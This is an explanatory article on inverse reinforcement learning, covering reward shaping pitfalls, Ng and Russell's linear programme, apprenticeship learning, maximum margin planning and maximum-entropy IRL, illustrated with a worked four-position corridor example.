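# Inverse reinforcement learning and rewards learned from demonstrations

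## Why learn a reward function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world or each step of a task, and a learning program tries to maximise the total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the reward function and the program works out how to behave. IRL instead starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task, and infers a reward function that would explain what the demonstrator did. Engineers use it mainly because good reward functions are hard to write. Economists and researchers who study animal behaviour are interested in the problem because they want to know what the people or animals they observe are trying to achieve.

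### The basic model

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state s and picks an action a. A transition function T(s' | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s', which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R gives a number at each step. In its simplest form, R(s), it depends only on the state, but it can also depend on the action and the next state. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

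A policy π says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Following a policy produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step late and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps late.

Chance may affect the transitions, so the quantity that matters is the expected return. The value function gives it for each starting state under a policy π:

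V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s, actions chosen by π]

The closely related Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action a first and following π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V^π(s'), summed over the possible next states s'

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its value function V* and Q-function Q* satisfy the Bellman equation, V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s, a), so a state's value equals that of the best action available there. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the oldest way to solve this equation, which is to start from any guess at the values, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the new guess and repeat. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on V*. The optimal policy then picks the action with the highest Q* in each state.

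A corridor with four positions, numbered 1 to 4, is small enough to solve by hand. A robot in the corridor can move left, move right or stay, and moving left from position 1 leaves it where it is. Position 4 is absorbing, meaning no action leads out of it. The robot collects the reward R(s) for every step it spends in position s, including each step it remains in position 4, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The demonstrator always moves right.

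Suppose position 4 has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, written R = (0, 0, 0, 1). The value of position 4 is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Position 3 is one step away, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Multiplying by 0.9 for each further step gives 8.1 for position 2 and 7.29 for position 1.

| Position | R | V* | Q* of left | Q* of stay | Q* of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
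| 1 | 0 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 6.56 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.1 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Moving right has the highest Q-value in each of the first three positions, so the demonstrator's policy is optimal for this reward.

### How hand-written rewards go wrong

In a larger task, a learner rewarded only at the goal may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, because it was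 rewarded for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

Their account of the circling appears in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of that name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Klassen illustrates the failure with a short chain of states in which every move has a reward of -1, a move in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. Moving forward and then back gives a total reward of 1. Without discounting, a learner can repeat these two moves forever and eventually collect more reward than it could by reaching the goal.

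Discounting does not solve this problem, as the corridor shows. Keep R = (0, 0, 0, 1) and add a bonus of 3 each time the robot moves one position to the right. From position 3, entering position 4 is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Stepping back to position 2 and then moving between 2 and 3 forever is worth 2.7 / (1 − 0.81), or about 14.2, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. With a bonus of 2, entering position 4 is worth 11 and moving back and forth is worth about 9.5, so the robot enters the goal. The optimal behaviour changes at a bonus of roughly 2.4, which is not obvious from the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell identified potential shaping, a kind of bonus that cannot cause this problem, in which moving back takes away what the robot gained by moving forward.

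Practitioners do not always take such precautions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten of them closely. Thirteen of the 19 rewarded cars for following rules of thumb about good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, or staying in one lane. Such rules are easy to defend but sometimes wrong, since a penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used rewards of this sort, and none of the eight discussed any guarantee that they left the best policy unchanged.

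Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed the higher total reward.

The two that passed did badly on a more demanding test, which works out how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. If p is the chance of arriving safely, the break-even point solves

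G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a reward totals 0 for staying parked, 100 for arriving and −50 for crashing. The break-even probability of arriving is 1/3, so this reward favours setting out even when almost two trips in three end in a crash. Even the most cautious of the nine published rewards would favour setting out under a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, based on a rough estimate of their crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply, but the other eight did not.

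Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because a learner that starts out driving badly and receives a large penalty for each collision may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a reasonably good policy, or raise the penalty in stages to its proper value. If the penalty stays low permanently, a value chosen to make training easier becomes part of the task definition.

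Eight of the research teams also told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, all in much the same way. They added up several weighted terms, trained a car, watched it drive, and adjusted the terms or the weights until they were satisfied. This trial and error catches blatant loopholes like the circling bicycle. It also tunes the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, and Knox and colleagues knew of no research on how that affects the reward when someone uses it elsewhere.

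Reward functions that many groups share also have loopholes. HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, provides a reward function for each task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested the walking and crawling rewards with two simple scripts, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both scripts earned rewards comparable to those of the best-scoring learned policies.

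Language models now write reward code that usually outscores code written by people. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that one such system, Eureka, beat expert rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. High scores do not guarantee the intended behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a policy trained on language-model-written reward code to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

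### The inverse problem

A written description of a task usually states what to achieve but leaves out much of how to achieve it. A demonstration shows some of both, and people can often demonstrate a task when they could not write a reward function for it. In their 2004 paper *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng give the example of driving, where a good driver balances many considerations at once and it may be difficult to write down exactly how to weigh them.

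Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, asked what reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour. Two years later, Ng and Russell formalised the question in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They take a Markov decision process without its reward function and a policy they assume to be optimal, and look for the reward functions that make that policy optimal. They also treat a harder, more realistic case in which the learner has only a limited number of recorded trajectories instead of the whole policy. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task more loosely as finding the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour, which allows for demonstrators who make mistakes.

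In the corridor, the learner is given the positions, the actions and their effects, γ, and a recording of the demonstrator moving right from position 1 to position 4. The goal is to recover R = (0, 0, 0, 1), but other reward functions fit the recording equally well, including one that is zero everywhere.

One of the two uses Ng and Russell had in mind was teaching a machine a skill. Arora and Doshi describe the best-known early success, in which researchers recorded an expert flying a remote-controlled helicopter and used IRL to learn how the expert weighed 24 features of the flight. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with the resulting reward function to teach a real helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

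The other use was to find out what an agent wants. Rawat and Rust give a recent example from Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Their 360-million-parameter model captures how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Economists have long estimated preferences from choices in a similar way, because preferences help to predict responses to untried policies. Denmark has kept its tax on new cars very high for decades, so past data are little help in predicting the effects of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated the alternatives. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide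 emissions.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these uses have different standards of success. An engineer who wants a machine to imitate a skill can use an inaccurate reward function as long as it helps produce the right behaviour. Someone who wants to know the demonstrator's preferences needs an accurate one, because the reward function is what they are trying to find. A robot trained on R = (0, 1, 2, 3) would walk to the end of the corridor just as the demonstrator does. But if the demonstrator cares only about position 4, this reward is wrong about positions 2 and 3, and a prediction based on it could also be wrong.

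### Copying actions without a reward

Behavioural cloning uses demonstrations more directly. It treats each recorded pair of state and action as a labelled example and trains a model to predict the action from the state. In the corridor, it would learn only to move right in positions 1, 2 and 3.

Cloning requires no reward function or model of the environment. Rawat and Rust note that it also doesn't assume the demonstrator acts optimally. IRL typically has to solve the decision process repeatedly while it searches for a reward whose optimal behaviour matches the recordings, which takes a lot of computation for large problems. However, cloning requires data on the demonstrator's actions. A video of a person folding a shirt does not record the motor commands that a robot arm would need. This is one reason image-based rewards, now common in robotics, are attractive.

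The main argument for inferring a reward is that it can remain useful when the recorded actions do not. If someone crosses two wires in the corridor robot, the command "right" moves it left and "left" moves it right. A clone keeps issuing "right" and gets stuck at position 1. A robot that has learned R = (0, 0, 0, 1) and has a correct model of the new wiring can make a new plan and reach position 4. Arora and Doshi trace this argument to Russell, who held that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy, since even a small change in how the environment responds can make a learned policy unusable. A reward can also help when the demonstrations have gaps. If every demonstration starts at position 2, a clone has no example of what to do at position 1, but a planner with the right reward can work it out. Both examples assume that the robot has learned the right reward, which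 the demonstrator's moves alone do not determine.

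## Solving for rewards that make the demonstrations optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. These rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can check or solve quickly. Many rewards satisfy them, so Ng and Russell also needed a rule for choosing one. Later methods still choose rewards under which the demonstrator performs well, but are no longer meant to recover the demonstrator's actual reward.

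### The optimality condition

Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy. The learner can label the actions separately in each state, so let a₁ be whichever action the demonstrator takes there. In the corridor, a₁ is "right".

Each action a has a transition matrix P_a with one row per state, and the row lists the probability of each possible next state. The rewards and values form columns R and V with one number per state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition line by line. The value of a state under the demonstrator's policy is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads:

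V = R + γP_a₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse always exists because γ is below 1.

A policy is optimal exactly when nobody can improve on it by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Both actions collect the same R(s) in the current state, so only the value of the next state matters. For every other action a, this requires P_a₁V ⪰ P_aV, where ⪰ means "at least as large in every entry". Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

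(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ⪰ 0 for every other action a

The first factor is the change in the chances of each next state when the demonstrator takes a₁ instead of a. The second equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, which adds up discounted visits: its entry in row i and column j is the discounted number of steps that a demonstrator starting in i spends in j. In the corridor it looks like this:

| Start | Steps in 1 | Steps in 2 | Steps in 3 | Steps in 4 |
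|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Multiplying a row by the rewards gives the value of that starting state. The left-hand side is therefore the value of the next state under the demonstrator's action minus its value under the alternative.

In position 1, moving right leads to position 2, while moving left or staying leads back to position 1, so the condition there is V₂ ≥ V₁. Position 2 requires V₃ to be at least V₂ and V₁, and position 3 requires V₄ to be at least V₃ and V₂. In position 4 all actions have the same effect, so there is nothing to check. Together these say V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₃ ≤ V₄. In terms of the rewards, with R₁ standing for R(1) and so on, they become:

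- R₄ ≥ R₃
- 0.1R₃ + 0.9R₄ ≥ R₂
- 0.1R₂ + 0.09R₃ + 0.81R₄ ≥ R₁

The weights on each left-hand side add up to 1, so a position's reward can be no higher than a weighted average of the rewards further along. Otherwise, the robot would do better to stop at that position. The rewards (0, 0.95, 0, 1) break the second inequality because the 0.95 at position 2 is higher than the weighted average, 0.9.

Four quite different rewards pass:

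| R | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ | V₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | 8.13 | 9.03 | 9.67 | 10 |
| (0, 0, −1, 1) | 6.48 | 7.2 | 8 | 10 |

Under the first, all actions are equally good. The third rewards the robot for getting closer, and the fourth penalizes position 3 but still makes it worth crossing. The feasible set, meaning all the rewards that pass, also contains every positive multiple and every weighted average of these. The general theory of equivalent rewards explains which of these differences matter. A reward that is the same in every state always passes, as Zhu and colleagues note, because it makes no action better than another.

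Some behaviour has no reward that makes it strictly best. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) shows this with a geometric version of the condition. For example, if a demonstrator paces between positions 2 and 3, moving right from 2 is strictly better than staying only if V₃ > V₂, and moving left from 3 is strictly better than staying only if V₂ > V₃. Both can't be true, so rewards that depend only on position can make pacing at most as good as standing still.

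### Choosing one reward with a linear programme

Ng and Russell proposed two preferences for choosing among the feasible rewards. The reward should make the demonstrator's action clearly better than the next-best action, and it should be simple, with few states having a reward other than zero. Their linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, combines the two:

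maximise Σ over s of [min over a ≠ a₁ of ((P_a₁ − P_a)V)(s)] − λ Σ over s of |R(s)|

The solution must satisfy the optimality condition, and every reward must lie between −R_max and R_max. Without these bounds, scaling up all the rewards could make the margin arbitrarily large. The analyst sets λ, the penalty on each unit of reward. The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but standard extra variables put them in linear form. For the minimum, the programme has one extra variable per state, requires the advantage over each alternative to be at least that variable, and maximises the sum of these variables.

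In the corridor, the next-best action in the first three positions is to stay (in position 1, moving left has the same effect). The margins are V₂ − V₁, V₃ − V₂ and V₄ − V₃. They add up to V₄ − V₁, which the table of discounted visits turns into

2.71R₄ − 0.81R₃ − 0.9R₂ − R₁

With rewards between −1 and 1, the programme can now decide on each position separately. Raising R₄ from 0 to 1 adds 2.71 to the margin and costs λ, so it is worthwhile as long as λ is below 2.71. Lowering R₁ to −1 adds 1 and also costs λ. The same reasoning for positions 2 and 3 gives the full answer:

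| λ | Selected reward |
|---|---|
| below 0.81 | (−1, −1, −1, 1) |
| 0.81 to 0.9 | (−1, −1, 0, 1) |
| 0.9 to 1 | (−1, 0, 0, 1) |
| 1 to 2.71 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| above 2.71 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The demonstrations are the same in every row, so the analyst's choice of penalty determines the reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a critical λ above which the recovered reward is zero everywhere, and suggest searching for a value just below it to get the simplest useful reward. In the corridor this gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which is correct only because the demonstrator's reward is zero in all positions but one. If the demonstrator's reward were (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), no value of λ would recover it, because positive rewards at positions 2 and 3 reduce the margin and increase the penalty.

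When the true reward suits these preferences, the method can recover a reward close to it. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16-by-16 grid where 10% of moves went in a random direction. They gave the programme the full optimal policy and set λ to 2. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one. A random reward would score about 0 and a perfect match 1. The recovered reward's optimal policy agreed with the true one in 94% of the grid's cells, and the solver took 1.65 seconds.

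The programme also needs the transition probabilities, which a learner often has to estimate from data. Komanduru and Honorio solved for rewards using estimated transitions in random decision processes with five or seven states, then checked whether each reward made the demonstrator's policy optimal under the true transitions. Ng and Russell's programme often failed this check, even with many samples. It allows a margin of zero in any one state, and a small error in the estimates can make that margin negative.

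Their alternative looks for the smallest rewards that make every margin at least 1. It succeeded in almost all trials once it had enough samples. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and grows without limit as the advantage of the demonstrator's actions over others shrinks towards zero. When applied to the first three positions of the corridor, this rule selects yet another reward, about (−0.1, 0, 0, 1.11).

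### Learning from recordings with features

So far the learner has known the demonstrator's action in every state. Real learners usually have only some recordings of the demonstrator, and there may be too many states to give each its own reward. Ng and Russell's third algorithm, outlined in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, handles this case. The algorithm describes each state by features φ(s), such as a car's speed or lane, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s). It then looks for weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy generated so far, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and repeats with that policy included.

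Abbeel and Ng turned this loop into a method with a guarantee in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that a weighted sum of features makes a policy's expected return a weighted sum too:

E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)] = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)]

The list μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature along its trajectories. The learner can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the recordings, without knowing the weights. In the corridor, with one feature per position and a start at position 1, μ_E is (1, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29), the first row of the table of visits. Its dot product with the weights (0, 0, 0, 1) is 7.29, the value of position 1.

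The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that give the demonstrator the largest lead over the best of the policies found so far. This is the guess at the reward.
3. Stop if the lead is no more than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for these weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

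Step 2 is the same problem as finding the widest gap between two groups of points, which a standard classification method, the support vector machine, solves. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that doesn't need this kind of solver. It keeps a point that averages the feature expectations found so far. After each new policy, it moves this point as close as possible to μ_E and uses the remaining difference as the next weights. The two versions converged at similar speeds in their tests.

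In the corridor, suppose the starting policy is to stay at position 1, with feature expectations (10, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting these from μ_E gives (−9, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29), and scaling the result to length 1 gives weights of about (−0.77, 0.08, 0.07, 0.63). The optimal policy for these weights is to keep moving right. Its feature expectations equal μ_E, so the algorithm stops after one round.

The robot now behaves exactly like the demonstrator, but the reward it used is wrong. The reward includes a large penalty for position 1 only because the starting policy kept the robot there. Starting with a policy that moves the robot to position 2 and stops it there would have produced weights of about (0, −0.74, 0.07, 0.67) and the same final behaviour.

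### Why the true reward is not needed

If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's, then for any weights w of length at most 1,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The true weights are among these, so the policy's return on the true reward is within ε of the demonstrator's, and the learner doesn't have to identify that reward.

When the algorithm stops, it guarantees that for every possible w, at least one policy on its list does nearly as well as the demonstrator. A person can inspect the list and choose a policy. Or the learner can compute the mixture of policies whose feature expectations come closest to μ_E, then pick one policy at random at the start of each run, using the mixture's weights as probabilities.

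Abbeel and Ng prove that for k features the number of rounds is at most of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). They also prove that the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of recordings is at least

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

This bound is cautious. With four features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 4,060 recordings, although one is enough in the corridor, where nothing is random. In Abbeel and Ng's test on a 128-by-128 grid, where 30% of moves went in a random direction, a few recordings brought the learner close to the demonstrator's performance. Methods that copied actions directly needed far more recordings or never reached that level.

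The guarantee also weakens if the demonstrator cares about something that no feature records, because the learner's possible shortfall then grows in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out. The guarantee applies to only one environment. Two policies with equal returns in the corridor may have used different rewards, which could lead to different behaviour once the corridor changes.

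### The driving experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulator of a three-lane highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and could steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded which of these five positions the car was in and how far it was from the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and chose one of the resulting policies by inspection.

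The styles included some very bad driving, to test whether the method would learn whatever style it was shown. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right, and the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. A third driver used the right lane and went off the road to avoid cars. A fourth drove off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit cars in the right lane. The fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. The table gives the feature expectations as percentages of discounted driving time, and the learned weight on collisions.

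| Style | Colliding: demonstrator | Colliding: learner | Right lane: demonstrator | Right lane: learner | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 60.4 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7 | 13.3 | 47.0 | 57.6 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 74.5 | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0 | 5.7 | 29.1 | 26.7 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.009 |

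The learned driving resembled the demonstration in every case, though less closely for the nasty driver, who used the right lane 47% of the time while the learner used it 58%. These styles had no specified true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure how much return the learner lost. The weights mostly make sense. They penalize collisions for the nice drivers, reward them for the nasty ones, and give them little importance for the driver who ignored them. But the theory guarantees nothing about the weights, so this result, though welcome, is not evidence that the method recovers what a driver wants.

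### Maximum margin planning

A robot that crosses open country faces a new map on every trip, with a different start and goal. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted to use example routes on several maps to learn how to plan good routes on new ones. They aimed to find weights that would make a route planner reproduce the examples, and made no claim about the demonstrator's real reward.

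The method asks for a larger margin over worse routes. Let f(y) be the feature totals along a route y, and let L(y) measure how far y departs from the demonstrated route, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. For every route y on the same map, the weights should satisfy

w · f(demonstrated) + ζ ≥ w · f(y) + L(y)

A route must therefore lose to the demonstrated one by at least one for each extra place it strays through. The slack ζ allows for examples that cannot meet this standard. In its basic form, the method minimises ½‖w‖² plus a constant times the average slack, which keeps both the weights and the violations small.

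Checking every route would take too long, but the learner only needs to check the one that comes closest to breaking the inequality. The planner finds it by searching with the current weights plus a bonus for straying from the demonstrated route. The learner then raises the weights of features that the demonstrated route has more of, lowers those that the planner's route has more of, shrinks all the weights slightly and repeats. Each round needs only an ordinary route planner, and fast ones already existed.

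Ratliff and colleagues first trained maximum margin planning on a satellite image with a single example route. In a different part of the image, the planner followed roads if the example had followed a road, and kept to the trees if the example had done so. In a second experiment, with laser measurements taken from a helicopter, they compared the method with a classifier that predicted the next move directly. The classifier typically chose the right move 70 to 85% of the time, but its routes matched the examples poorly because a route requires many correct moves in a row. Labelling areas by hand as low, medium or high cost also gave clearly worse routes, even though the person doing it had already seen the costs the method had learned.

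### When the demonstrator makes a mistake

Suppose the corridor's demonstrator mistakenly spends one extra step at position 2 before walking on. If the learner treats this recording as optimal, staying and moving right must both be best at position 2. Then V₂ = V₃, so R₂ = 0.1R₃ + 0.9R₄. The true reward (0, 0, 0, 1) no longer satisfies this equation, but (0, 0.9, 0, 1) does, and it gives position 2 almost as much reward as the goal.

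Requiring a margin makes the problem worse. The hesitant recording's feature expectations, (1, 1.71, 0.729, 6.561), are exactly 90% of those for walking straight to position 4 plus 10% of those for walking to position 2 and stopping forever. For any weights, the hesitant route's return is the same weighted average of the other two returns, so it can't exceed both. No reward satisfies the constraints of maximum margin planning here without slack, and the weights then depend on the analyst's choice of loss and slack penalty.

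In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) raise this objection to maximum margin planning, a method their co-author Bagnell had helped develop. They argue that the problem is common because people make mistakes and a planner's model rarely includes everything that influences them. They tested several methods on 7,403 Pittsburgh taxi trips held out from training. The routes predicted by maximum margin planning shared 75.3% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 72.4% for always predicting the fastest route and 78.8% for their own probabilistic method.

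Matching feature expectations has a different problem with the hesitant demonstrator. When Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from a policy of staying at position 1, it finds the two simpler policies and mixes them in the proportions above. The resulting robot walks straight to the goal on nine runs out of ten and otherwise stops at position 2 forever. Its expected return equals the demonstrator's for every reward based on position, so the guarantee holds, but nobody watching the demonstration would want a robot that sometimes never reaches the goal. A robot that waits at position 2 with a probability of about 53% at each step, and otherwise moves right, matches the same totals and always reaches the goal eventually. Ziebart and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing between such solutions.

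Ng and Russell's linear programme can also fail when a demonstrator pursues one target and then another. The moves may contradict each other, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the programme is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They divide the recording into segments with one target each and solve for a separate reward in each segment, which requires knowing or estimating where the segments begin.

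Another approach is to loosen the inequalities. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a tolerance and accept any reward under which the best policy outperforms that demonstrator by no more than the tolerance. The corridor's demonstrator loses about 0.73 of a possible 7.29 by hesitating for one step, so a tolerance of 0.73 makes (0, 0, 0, 1) feasible again. With several demonstrators, the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every tolerance. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can narrow the set to rewards that make the right policy optimal, even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal. Someone has to supply the tolerances, though, and one that is too small can exclude the true reward. Rewards that are equal everywhere still pass, so the learner again needs an extra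 rule for choosing among the feasible rewards.

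## Probabilistic inference from imperfect demonstrators

If the learner assumes that every recorded action is optimal, a single hesitation in the corridor rules out the true reward (0, 0, 0, 1). Economists had the same problem when they modelled people's choices over time. Rawat and Rust explain that an optimal policy normally picks a single action in each state, so every other action has zero probability. Such a model cannot explain why two people in the same situation choose differently. The usual remedy is a behavioural model that gives every action some probability and better actions more. The learner can then compare rewards by how probable they make the recordings.

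### Noisy choices of actions

The Boltzmann-rational model makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, b)), summed over all actions b

The number β describes how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the behaviour approaches the optimal policy. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) write in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the model is widely used in economics, psychology and AI. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, so it has the same effect as doubling β. Most analysts therefore fix β in advance.

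With the reward (0, 0, 0, 1), a demonstrator at position 2 of the corridor behaves as follows:

| β | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 26.8% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 1.7% | 98.2% |

Moving left is less likely than staying because it wastes two steps instead of one. At β = 5, the recording with one hesitation has a probability of about 1.6% under the true reward, excluding the time at position 4, where the choice of action makes no difference. This probability is low, but the recording no longer rules out the true reward.

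Ziebart and colleagues found a flaw in this model. Suppose three routes lead from A to B and all have the same total reward. Route 3 has its own road out of A, while routes 1 and 2 share a road at first and then split. At A the driver has two actions that lead to equally good routes, so each action gets a probability of 50%. Route 3 therefore gets 50%, and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The probabilities are different for the return trip, although the roads are the same. The model divides probability separately at each junction, so it gives too little to routes through areas with many branches. The route with the highest reward may not even be the most probable one.

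### Maximum entropy over whole paths

Ziebart and colleagues avoided this by giving probabilities to whole paths. They started from the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path ζ, and let f̃ be their average over the demonstrations. The learner needs a probability for each path such that

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃, summed over all paths

Many distributions satisfy this. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. This distribution favours one path over another only as far as the features require.

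To find it, give each feature a Lagrange multiplier, collect these in a list w, and add a multiplier c to make the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity to maximise is

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + w · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + c(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Setting its derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + c = 0, and therefore

P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(ζ))

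The multipliers serve as reward weights, and w · f(ζ) is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, so each of the three routes has probability one third. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.7.

The remaining task is to find w. The average log probability of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w · f̃ − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z(w) is the model's expected feature totals, so

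∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | w) f(ζ)

The gradient of L is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If the drivers used motorways more than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on motorways. When the outcome of every move is certain, L has no local maxima lower than its global maximum, so the search can't get stuck at one. The two sets of counts match at the maximum of L, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learner's return also applies.

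Suppose that 60% of drivers take route 3, and that the only feature records whether a driver took it. With a weight of zero, the model gives route 3 a probability of 33%, so the gradient is 0.27 and the weight rises. It settles where exp(w) / (exp(w) + 2) = 0.6, at w = log 3, or about 1.1. The model then splits the remaining 40% evenly between routes 1 and 2, since no feature distinguishes them. The action-based model would fit the same drivers with a weight of only 0.4. If the drivers took each route equally often, its weight would be negative, wrongly implying that they disliked route 3.

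### The backward and forward passes

A road network has far too many paths to list, but the learner can compute the expected counts without listing them:

1. **Backward pass.** Set Z = 1 at the destination. For every action in every other state, multiply exp(reward) by the Z of the next state. A state's own Z is the sum over its actions. Repeat for a large fixed number of rounds.
2. **Action probabilities.** Divide the number for each action by the Z of its state.
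3. **Forward pass.** Put a probability of 1 on the starting state, move it through the network one step at a time using the action probabilities, and add up the visits to each state.
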